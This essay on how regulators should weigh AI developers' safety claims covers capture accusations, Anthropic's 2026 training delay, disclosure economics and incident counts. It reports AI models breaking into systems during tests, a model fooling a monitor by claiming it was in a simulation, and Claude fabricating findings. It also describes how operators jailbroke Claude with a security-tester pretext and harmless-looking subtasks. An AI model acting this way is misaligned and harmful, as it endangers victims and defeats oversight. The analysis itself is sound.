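Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it and turns them to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", and added that Sacks's accusation was convenient for people in the White House and at other AI companies who wanted to go faster.

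Less partisan critics soon made the same charge. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two companies appeared to be courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, PBS News, September 2026). Hussain repeats a stronger allegation from the *New York Post*, that the companies oversold "rogue AI" incidents to keep out future competitors. That allegation fits poorly with Anthropic's conduct in July, because a company trying to cause alarm would be unlikely to begin by describing its own models' break-ins as mostly operational.

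Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' safety views are "very genuinely held", but that cheaper rivals leave the companies commercially vulnerable. He fears a "safety cartel", in which the leading developers decide which risks are acceptable and who may compete. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of the calls for a slowdown "very suspicious", but she too thinks the companies have real safety concerns alongside their commercial ones.

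In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had kept arguing for regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture. He also argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible reason for companies to accept a slowdown, but it also means that Anthropic gives up little by supporting one, so its support is weak evidence of sincerity.

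What a developer gains from a warning doesn't settle whether the warning is true. Suppose a company that sells water filters reports lead in a town's pipes. It will sell more filters if the residents believe it, but the town should still test the water. The company's motive is a reason to discount its word, but not test results that someone else can reproduce. The same applies to the AI developers' opponents. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has dismissed the "doomsday narratives", and he could be right even though developers would buy Nvidia's chips more slowly if they slowed their work.

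A regulator can also look for signs of capture in the proposed rules, without deciding who is sincere. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, mandatory testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the plan would let regulators block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. That power would restrict the leading developers first, including Anthropic, so the plan is hard to explain as only a way to keep out competitors. But the cost of the audits would fall hardest on smaller entrants. A legislator could accept the blocking power but apply the expensive duties only to models above a set level of capability.

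Another danger is that large companies will comply with a rule only formally and still gain the good reputation that comes with compliance. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined developer could not game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, alongside its own safety policy. He thinks this shows that the company will make one submission for the law and another "for real".

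Regulators should also compare a company's public position with the legal text it circulates. In a November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not shield companies from liability. Both positions go against Anthropic's narrow commercial interest. But according to Nathan Calvin, a draft bill that Anthropic had earlier shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. Either Anthropic had changed its mind by November, or it was willing to accept terms in a bill that Amodei publicly opposed.

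### Calvin's complaints and Amodei's list of costs

That bill was the last of the nine complaints on Calvin's list, which also includes the letter to Congress about the break-ins. Several others concern speed. Calvin cited deals for $500 billion of computing power, an in-house chip team, and heavy spending on using AI to accelerate research. He also objected that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it could not show the risks were under control. On this view, a company that warns about the pace of AI should not spend so much on speeding it up.

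Amodei replied at length in October 2026, and Mowshowitz reproduced the answer on his blog, thezvi. Amodei described the spending on chips, computing and research as ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown. He defended the changes to the safety policy as necessary for flexibility. He also listed choices from the past year that had helped safety and hurt Anthropic commercially, and claimed that they far outweighed the ones Calvin had listed.

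A sacrifice is evidence of a company's sincerity only if the company would not have made it for other reasons. A restaurant that closes for a week to deal with rats has not shown unusual concern for hygiene if an inspector was about to visit. Some of Amodei's examples meet this test better than others.

Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons help are probably his best example. He wrote that they block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors win customers by advertising more permissive models. Those competitors provide a baseline, since a company that cared only about sales would presumably filter about as much as they do. Anthropic's sales records could show how much business it lost. But a company can lose sales because of a strict policy and still apply it carelessly, as Anthropic did when it left the filters off its contractors' conversations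 for almost a year.

Anthropic's delayed release of its Mythos models is harder to judge. It had the models in February 2026 but gave only a limited set of partners access until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks the delay probably used up a good part of a several-month lead. But releasing such a model to everyone might have brought lawsuits or government intervention, so a purely commercial company might have waited too. A regulator would also want to know whether Anthropic had enough computing capacity in February to serve the general public.

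Amodei's support for chip export controls is the weakest evidence. He wrote that it has caused trouble with business partners on whom Anthropic depends, but the controls also hold back Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with Anthropic's. The company's refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled firms is somewhat better evidence, because Anthropic directly gives up revenue. Amodei says the company refuses these sales to avoid helping China's military and intelligence services.

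He also cited his public call in June for the government to have the power to block model releases. This was a smaller sacrifice than losing a sale, but officials could use that power against Anthropic, and he says the call drew intense attacks.

Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples involved substantial sacrifices and sees no "nefarious schemes" behind them. He also thinks that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice, in ways that are not obvious to the public. If so, comparing the two lists cannot settle the argument, and the useful evidence would be internal records from before each decision that show which alternatives managers considered and what they expected to lose by each.

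In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. He was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He held the release for further tests, and after nearly a week staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. The delay was short, but it came at an awkward moment for Anthropic and before the public knew of the warning, so publicity is a less likely motive.

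Regulators should give developers less credit for promises than for acts. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had still not published the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised for ASL-4. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old commitment and that its current policy did define ASL-4 capability thresholds. Even by its own account, the company changed the commitment before it could delay anything.

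### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as writing that the company did this "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

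Mathur reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical employees had already moved from teams that train and run models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, were following. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future models.

Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence that its warnings are sincere than an essay is. Amodei described leading US developers as rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could use up a large part of a lead. Anthropic also acted alone, so its competitors were not held back as they would have been in a coordinated slowdown. An executive who privately thought the warnings were nonsense would have had much less reason to accept the delay.

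Several things partly offset Anthropic's losses from the delay, though. Amodei conceded in a footnote that smaller-scale work was continuing and would recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it, according to Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Much of the effort also protects Anthropic's property. The company says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters that make its weights harder to steal. A developer with no interest in catastrophic risk would want these protections too. The transfers to alignment and monitoring are better evidence of concern about that risk, although Anthropic also has a commercial reason to make them, because a model that attacks strangers' computers is hard to sell.

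Anthropic's announcement of the delay could not have increased the price of its share offering, because the company had already raised $81 billion from the offering, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. The Associated Press gave no cause, and the price had already been recovering from a fall the week before, so investors may have liked the delay, been indifferent to it, or reacted to something else. Since the shares rose, a lower share price can't be counted as a sacrifice Anthropic made by delaying.

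Press accounts also differed on what Anthropic had stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN story carried by Scripps News, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but noted that the company had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. A regulator should find out which models the pause covers.

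To measure how much Anthropic gave up, the regulator would need the training schedule as it stood before the decision, the computing time reserved for November, and a record of how that computing power was used instead. The date of the decision also matters, because investors buying shares on 19 November would have wanted to know about the decision. The announcement deserves a good deal of credit if the hardware was ready and the staff were waiting, but little if the model was going to be late anyway. Even in the first case, it would show that Anthropic's leaders take the risk seriously, not that six weeks is enough to reduce it.

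### Precedents from tobacco, drugs and chemicals

Companies had conflicts of interest over evidence of harm long before AI. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to classify how companies can manage information about risk. It describes four practices, each of which has a well-documented industrial case: influencing what research happens, controlling who sees the results, shaping how far people trust them, and avoiding acknowledging the risk.

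In 1954 most of the large US cigarette companies announced in newspaper advertisements that they would fund research into smoking and health. Half a century later, in the US government's racketeering case against the industry, Judge Gladys Kessler found that company lawyers had chosen some of the projects because they would be useful in court. An AI developer has a similar opportunity whenever it decides which tests to run. When Anthropic explained its incidents in July 2026, it had not published any reruns of them.

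DuPont controlled who saw its results. By 1981 it had evidence that PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The US Environmental Protection Agency later accused the company of failing to report this and other findings, and in 2005 DuPont agreed to a settlement worth $16.5 million without admitting liability. Google's conduct in 2026 raises a milder version of the same concern. According to KTVU, the company disclosed only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal* that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May.

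Merck's defence of its painkiller Vioxx is the closest parallel to a dispute over attribution. In a large trial published in 2000, patients taking Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients taking an older drug, naproxen. Merck said this was because naproxen protected the heart. In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration warned Merck for promoting this explanation without disclosing that it was hypothetical, or that Vioxx itself might be causing clots. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show which explanation was right. A later trial with a placebo group found a higher risk with Vioxx, which led Merck to withdraw the drug in 2004. Rerunning an AI incident serves the same purpose as the later trial, which is to test competing explanations.

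Tobacco executives also refused to acknowledge a risk. In April 1994 the heads of seven US companies told a congressional subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Brown & Williamson was one of the seven, and its general counsel had written in 1963 that nicotine is addictive.

Ezell and Bucknall list seven types of remedy, including independent risk assessment, narrower confidentiality, changes to liability, whistleblower protections and compulsory experiments. The Vioxx case is a good argument for compulsory experiments, but regulators should be more careful with the rest of the analogy.

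AI developers can gain by exaggerating a danger as well as by hiding it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) compared the industry's position with that of tobacco and oil companies that denied harm, and expected fear of liability and lost profits to lead AI companies to do the same. Five years later, Amodei was warning that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet, whereas cigarette companies never advertised that smoking caused lung cancer. A regulator who relies on the tobacco precedent will rightly search for hidden evidence of harm, but may accept alarming claims too readily because they seem to go against the company's interest.

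Outsiders could also study the harm more easily in the older cases. Epidemiologists could count deaths among smokers without a cigarette company's permission, and cigarettes changed slowly enough for decades of data to accumulate. No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers have no comparable deaths to count. Developers hold the most relevant transcripts and replace their models within months, so a finding may be out of date before anyone else can repeat it.

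The precedents also provide little evidence about intent at AI companies. Internal documents revealed what the tobacco companies knew, often decades later. Nothing Anthropic has published shows that its staff knew their July explanation was wrong when they gave it. A regulator would need the company's internal messages from that month to distinguish haste or wishful thinking from concealment.

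## How far a report should change a regulator's estimate

A regulator should discount an explanation that benefits the developer who gives it, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

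Odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a landlord would tell visitors that the street is quiet whether or not it is, the ratio is 1, and visitors learn nothing about the noise from the statement. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls such a signal neutral.

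A developer's motives affect the calculation only through this ratio, by changing how often the developer would give a particular account of an incident.

### Reassurances and admissions

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model's behaviour was a substantial cause of an incident, and puts the probability at 50% before reading the developer's report. (The percentages in this and the later worked examples are invented.) The developer would rather blame a fault in the systems around the model, which is cheaper to repair. If the model's behaviour was a substantial cause, the developer will still report a purely operational failure 60% of the time, whether from self-interest or honest error. If it was not, the developer will report an operational failure 95% of the time.

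Suppose the model's behaviour was a substantial cause of 100 out of 200 such incidents. The developer blames operations alone in 60 of those 100 and in 95 of the other 100. Of these 155 "operational only" reports, 60, or 39%, are wrong. Such a report therefore lowers the regulator's estimate of the chance that the model's behaviour was a substantial cause by only 11 percentage points, from 50% to 39%.

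An admission that the model was at fault has a much larger effect. The developer makes this admission in 40 of the 100 incidents where the model was at fault and in 5 of the 100 where it was not, so the likelihood ratio is 8 and the estimate rises to 89%.

Some developers gain more from alarm. Suppose such a developer blames the model 70% of the time when the model was a substantial cause and 30% of the time when it was not. The same admission raises the estimate only to 70%. If this developer says the failure was purely operational, the estimate falls to 30%, because the statement goes against its interest.

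Regulators often won't know which way a developer leans. If the two kinds of developer seem equally likely, the regulator can average their rates, and an admission then raises the estimate to 76%. Making developers declare their interests would narrow this down, but it might also lead them to disclose less. In Onuchic's *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2022), a seller discloses facts partly to steer buyers towards the goods that earn it the most. Once buyers can see which goods those are, steering no longer works and the seller may disclose less. This matters most for evidence that developers volunteer, and less when the regulator can demand the evidence.

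Using the first set of figures, a regulator who read Anthropic's mostly operational account of its break-ins in July 2026 would still have estimated a 39% chance that the models' behaviour mattered. That is high enough to justify asking for reruns of the incidents, as Casar did in August.

### What to infer from silence

Developers often publish nothing on a question, and a regulator has to interpret that silence too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer has made a dangerous finding, and that developers disclose such findings 70% of the time. Of 100 such developers, 20 would have a dangerous finding, and 6 of those would not disclose it. The other 80 would have nothing to disclose. Of the 86 silent developers, 6 would therefore have a dangerous finding, so silence should lower the regulator's estimate from 20% to 7%. If developers disclosed dangerous findings only 20% of the time,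 16 of 96 silent developers would have one, and silence should lower the estimate only to 17%.

Both results assume that a developer without a dangerous finding would say nothing. The inference reverses when everyone knows that the developer ran a test and would willingly publish a clean result. If it would publish a clean result 95% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time, then of 100 such developers, 14 would be silent about a dangerous result and 4 about a clean one, so silence raises the estimate of danger from 20% to 78%.

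Economists worked out the reasoning behind this in the early 1980s. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can be vague about the number, but he cannot lie. If he says there are at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Because buyers assume the lowest number consistent with what he says, the seller does best to state the exact number.

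Economists call this process unravelling. The seller with the best product discloses it, which lowers buyers' opinion of everyone still silent. The next best seller then discloses too, and so on down to the worst. Milgrom reached the same result and gave a regulated firm facing a regulator as one situation it could describe. He also pointed out that it rests on strong assumptions, since the buyer must be able to verify both the facts and the statement "I have reported everything I know".

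Regulators can seldom verify that. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the business. One answer, as Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu explain in *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), is that a company cannot prove it is uninformed, so a company with bad news can pretend to have no news. In the test example, if the regulator thinks there is only a 50% chance that the developer ran the test, silence raises the estimate from 20% to 29% instead of 78%. A regulator can therefore learn a great deal by establishing which tests took place, even before seeing any results.

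A developer can also conceal bad news through its choice of the period a report covers. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes fund managers who build a trading record in private for a length of time that investors do not know. A manager with poor early returns can leave them out and claim a shorter record. A developer could do the same by starting its count of incidents after a bad month, which is why Casar's question about the period of Anthropic's first search mattered. If a developer reports a test without saying when it took place, the regulator should assume that the result is old, because in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), senders pay to certify recent observations and leave old ones uncertified.

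A company may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to how bad its news is. It may fear lawsuits or may not want to help its competitors, which was Sam McCandlish's defence of Anthropic's redactions. In the theory of Bertomeu and colleagues, a company discloses when the value of its news, minus the cost of disclosing it, is at least the value outsiders assign to silent companies. Outsiders cannot see that cost, so they cannot tell whether a silent company has bad news or a high cost of disclosure. When the three economists fitted their theory to managers' earnings forecasts, they found that managers had volunteered bad news in a substantial share of them, which the classic models would rule out. But earnings come out eventually whatever managers forecast, whereas a failed safety test may never become public.

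A single disclosure rate for all bad news is probably too simple. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) reviews a model by Schantl and Wagenhofer in which companies disclose good news and very bad news but withhold news in between. They disclose the very bad news because hiding it would damage their reputations too much if it came out. If developers behave this way, silence is more reassuring about a catastrophic finding than about a moderately worrying one. Harsher penalties do not always increase disclosure. The same review describes a 2017 result by Dye in which higher damages for non-disclosure lead to less disclosure, because investors who expect compensation become less suspicious of silence. A regulator cannot expect compensation for a catastrophe, so that result may not carry over, but it is a reason to measure disclosure rates after a change in the law instead of assuming that they rose.

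People also tend to be too trusting when information is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had volunteers play a game in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough when they were shown nothing, unless they got repeated feedback. Regulators rarely get that feedback, because they seldom learn what a silent developer knew. They would do better to calculate how much a developer's silence should change their estimate than to rely on intuition.

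### Selected results

A developer can mislead by reporting only some of its results. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data. The seller can then do best by reporting the most favourable items, and the buyer should assume that each missing item is no better than the worst one reported. If a developer ran 40 safety tests and published the ten best scores, the lowest of which was 92%, a regulator should assume that the other 30 scored 92% or less.

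Selective publication can also greatly weaken the evidence from an experiment. Suppose an experiment supports a developer's claim 50% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises a regulator's estimate that the claim is true from 50% to 91%. But if the developer ran 20 independent experiments of this kind and published only one favourable result, the evidence is much weaker. The developer was almost certain to get at least one favourable result if the claim was true, and had a 64% chance of getting one even if it was false. The ratio drops to about 1.6, and the estimate rises only to 61%. The published experiment is the same in both cases, so a regulator cannot tell them apart without knowing how many experiments the developer ran.

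### Talk and diverging interests

Grossman and Milgrom assume that the seller cannot lie. This is reasonable for a transcript that an outsider can rerun, but not for a developer's statement of what it believes. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most research on communication into studies of people who can withhold verifiable facts but cannot lie about them, and studies of what economists call cheap talk, which people can make freely and nobody can check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor whose patients can confirm his medical school and the malpractice suits against him, but not his claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world.

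Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker with a stake in the listener's decision will in effect report only a range that contains the truth, and that under certain assumptions the report becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences converge. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that such an equilibrium exists, but confirmed the theorem.

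Suppose a developer privately knows a risk score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. The regulator will set restrictions at the score it expects, but the developer always wants them 10 points below the true score. The developer cannot credibly report the exact score, because the regulator would expect it to understate, but it can say "low" or "high". The two sides can settle on "low" for scores up to 70 and "high" for scores above that, with the regulator setting restrictions at 35 or 85, the midpoints of those ranges. At a score of exactly 70, the developer wants restrictions of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no preference between the two words.

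In this pattern "low" covers 70 points of the scale and "high" only 30, so a report of "low" narrows down the score less than a report of "high". If the gap between what the two sides want shrinks to 5 points, the developer can credibly distinguish three levels. With a gap of 25 points or more, the developer would say "low" whatever the score, so the regulator would learn nothing by asking.

Readers couldn't check most of Anthropic's July account of what its models had believed, because they had no transcripts or reruns to compare it with. In September Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, which outsiders can verify. Regulators could sort the claims in any report by whether an outsider can check them, and give the uncheckable ones only as much weight as the developer's interests allow.

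A developer can make its claims more credible by arranging to lose something if they turn out to be wrong. Grossman noted that a buyer cannot easily judge how well a car is built but can tell when it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns can replace a claim about quality. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes a similar argument about government pledges on AI, which it considers credible when backing down would hurt the government politically, reputationally or financially.

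Amodei promised to extend the November 2026 delay if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress. By this standard the promise is weak, because Anthropic alone decides whether it is satisfied. Warranties are also limited by what a developer can pay, so a developer can credibly promise to cover a broken test environment but not a global catastrophe.

### Warnings between rival developers

Competing developers have the same trouble believing one another. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes two rival AI labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab warned by its rival has to consider that the rival may be exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

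In the model, the labs may fall into what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, in which fear of losing their place in the race keeps their thresholds for action so high that even compelling warnings do not produce a coordinated response. A lab can also undermine trust in its evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning sound more severe. To be as credible as possible, a warning must rest on evidence that the rival can come close to verifying for itself.

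An invented example shows how much verification can matter. A lab's rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is real. The lab then sends it a warning, which the lab would do 70% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it were not. The rival's estimate rises to 21%, which may not be enough to make it stop work. If the rival could run the test itself, the lab would be less likely to send a false warning. If this cut the rate of false warnings from 30% to 3%, the same warning would raise the rival's estimate to 72%. A regulator could provide much of this benefit by checking the evidence for both companies, without either having to give the other its secrets.

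Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a contest to build artificial general intelligence in which the winner takes nearly everything. In some conditions, which the paper calls the suicide region, each competitor deploys early even though it expects a net loss after accounting for the risk of catastrophe. A higher risk of catastrophe makes this region larger.

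These models are theoretical, and neither shows that real companies behave this way. But they suggest that a developer in a race might well keep building even if it believed its own warning of danger. Continuing to build therefore tells a regulator little about whether the developer believes the warning, and the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1. This weakens the common inference, roughly implied by Nathan Calvin's complaints about Anthropic's spending, that a developer that keeps building does not believe its own warning. For the same reason, a rival's refusal to slow down is poor evidence that the warning was wrong.

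### Detection rates and incident counts

To compare incident counts, a regulator needs to know what share of each kind of incident the developer detects. Suppose a developer reports 100 cases of misuse and 10 of misalignment in one year. Misuse looks ten times as common. But the estimated total is the number of genuine reports divided by the detection rate, so if the developer detects 50% of misuse and only 5% of misalignment, both figures imply about 200 cases.

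Detection rates could easily differ this much. Developers have teams that look for malicious customers, and victims of fraud or hacking sometimes complain. A model that misbehaves during an internal task may leave no victim to complain, and until recently Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Misalignment can also cause monitors to miss it, as Anthropic found when one accepted Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation.

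Estimates based on small counts are also less certain than those based on large ones. Even if the detection rates are exactly right, chance makes 100 misuse reports compatible with roughly 170 to 230 events, and ten misalignment reports compatible with roughly 100 to 360. If the true detection rate for misalignment were 2% instead of 5%, the best estimate would be 500 events.

Rising counts are just as hard to interpret. A developer that doubles its detection rate from 5% to 10% will report twice as many incidents even if its models behave as before. A regulator who penalises the increase will encourage developers to look less carefully. Each count should therefore come with a description of how the developer searched, what it searched, and what changed since the last report. Counts also don't indicate severity, since one model breaking into a hospital's computer systems may matter more than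 a thousand phishing emails.

Anthropic's first search of its transcripts found three of the four break-ins now known, so it caught at most about 75% of all break-ins, and less if a later, wider search also missed some. An independent evaluator could measure detection more directly by planting known incidents in a developer's logs and counting how many the monitors find. However, planted incidents may be easier to spot than real ones, so the measured rate would probably be too high.

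### Reports that share a source

The same claim from several developers is stronger evidence if they reached it independently. Suppose three developers report that break-ins during their tests were purely operational, and the regulator wants to know whether some tendency common to current models was a substantial cause. With the earlier figures of 60% and 95%, three independent reports would lower the regulator's estimate from 50% to 20%. If the second and third developers only repeated the first, the estimate should stay near 39%, the same as after the first report alone.

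A regulator should ask how probable each new report was, given the earlier reports. Suppose a second developer relied on the same contractor's briefing and would have repeated the operational explanation 95% of the time if the models were at fault and 98% of the time if they were not. Its report would lower the regulator's estimate that the models were at fault from 39% to 38%.

Meta and Anthropic both blamed a misconfiguration for break-ins during tests run with Irregular. If both companies relied on Irregular's account of the network, a regulator has only one source for it. Developers could also make the same mistake if they use the same public tests, classify transcripts with the same AI model, or face the same threat of legislation.

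One company's disclosure can also prompt others. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks made similar announcements after Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans, and how waste-management firms did the same after Chambers Development announced a write-off. In both cases the companies were trying to influence how financial markets valued them. A burst of AI incident reports may similarly mean that one company's disclosure put pressure on the others to disclose, and a regulator shouldn't take it as a sign that the models have suddenly become worse. Each report may still contain new facts. The banks that followed Citibank were reporting on their own loans, so their figures were useful even though Citibank's announcement had influenced when they released them.

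### Where the probabilities come from

These calculations are only as accurate as the probabilities used in them. A regulator can base the starting estimate on the share of earlier incidents investigated by outsiders in which the model's behaviour turned out to matter. There are few such incidents, and investigators probably chose the more suspicious ones, which would make the share too high.

A regulator can judge how often a developer gives a reassuring account when its model was at fault by comparing the developer's first explanations with what later emerged. Anthropic withdrew its July explanation in September. That counts as one case, even though the explanation covered three incidents, because the company made a single judgement about all of them. This record omits developers that were wrong and never said so, so it makes first accounts look more reliable than they are. Google said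 nothing about its model's May break-ins until a newspaper asked, and that case belongs in the record used to estimate how often developers disclose incidents. With enough past disclosures, a regulator could use statistical methods like those of Bertomeu and colleagues, but AI developers have yet to make nearly as many disclosures as there were earnings forecasts in those economists' data.

Until there is more data, most of the figures will be judgements. Officials should write them down before they read the report, because afterwards it is easy to choose numbers that justify a conclusion they like. They should also repeat the calculation with other plausible values. In the table, each calculation starts from an estimate of 50%, and what changes is how often the developer says "operational only".

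| When the model was a substantial cause | When it was not | Estimate after "operational only" | Estimate after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 39% | 89% |
| 60% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| 60% | 80% | 43% | 67% |
| 30% | 95% | 24% | 93% |
| 90% | 95% | 49% | 67% |

In the first three rows, the rate of false admissions rises from 5% to 20%. This hardly changes the estimate after a reassurance, but it cuts the estimate after an admission from 89% to 67%. A regulator that receives an admission should therefore focus on whether the developer might have wrongly blamed its model. After a reassurance, it is more useful to find out how often the developer overlooks or denies its models' faults, because the estimate can range from 24% to 49% depending on that rate.

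The starting estimate matters just as much. With the figures in the first row, an official who begins at 20% should move to 14% after a report of "operational only", while a colleague who begins at 80% should move to 72%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same report, and they still disagree. They can agree on the likelihood ratio, so a regulator should record it separately from the starting estimate. Later reviewers can then see whether a disagreement was about the developer's report or about what each official believed before reading it. If a range of reasonable figures leads to the same action, the officials need no further analysis. If it does not, the calculation shows which figure to investigate next.

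## Checking evidence of misuse

A developer that reports misuse may be making one of several kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence. CSET sorts such claims into three stages. Plausibility is whether a system can do the harmful thing at all, performance is how well it does it, and observed use is whether people use it that way in the real world. Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry set out these stages at greater length in a 2024 paper.

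| Stage | What would confirm the claim | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | An outsider gets the same harmful result from the same model | Whether the result works in practice, and whether other tools give it too |
| Performance | People with the model do better than similar people without it | Whether anyone with bad intentions will use it |
| Observed use | The developer's records match evidence from victims or other investigators | How common the misuse is, and how much the model added |

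A single successful test is enough to establish plausibility. Failed tests prove much less, because a more skilled or patient person might succeed where the tester failed. Evidence of use also doesn't establish performance. For example, a forger might use a chatbot only to save typing, so catching him would prove observed use without showing that the chatbot made him a better forger.

CSET's scheme covers only the likelihood of misuse and leaves severity to other research, so regulators have to account for severity themselves. Weak evidence that AI could be misused to make a biological weapon can deserve more attention than strong evidence that it could be misused to write fake restaurant reviews.

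### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) contains the best-known claim of observed misuse. The company wrote that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology corporations, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days banning accounts, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. It said it had validated "a handful" of successful intrusions.

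Human operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. Their software then broke each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. The operators stepped in to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take.

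Anthropic's most quoted claim is that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company based this figure on the pace, volume and pattern of the activity, and published no count that a reader could repeat. The share depends heavily on what one counts. In the report's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the operator contributed between 1% and 14% of the total working time. But the operator also decided to attack, and counting decisions of that importance would give the humans a much larger share.

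Anthropic also argued that the speed of the operation, with thousands of requests at its peak and several per second, proved that the AI was working autonomously. That speed rules out a person typing each request, but it could come from either a model deciding what to do next or a conventional script working through a list. Transcripts would show the difference, but Anthropic did not publish any.

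Anthropic volunteered that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work. This admission makes the report more believable, since it weakens the claim that AI can run such attacks alone. It also means that a transcript in which Claude says a break-in succeeded does not prove that it did. Records from the victim's systems would prove it, but Anthropic named no victims and did not explain how it had validated the intrusions.

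Security researchers objected most to the lack of technical evidence. Investigators of a break-in usually publish indicators of compromise, traces of the attackers (such as network addresses) that other organisations can look for in their own systems. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* called these the most important details missing from Anthropic's account. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value" complained that Anthropic had given defenders no indicators and no hint of how it had identified the group.

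The missing indicators matter to a regulator because other companies could have searched their own logs for the same traces and, if they found them, independently corroborated Anthropic's account. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep some details private, including the victims' wishes, and it says it shared information with affected organisations and industry partners. A regulator can therefore ask for the same material in confidence and check it with the recipients.

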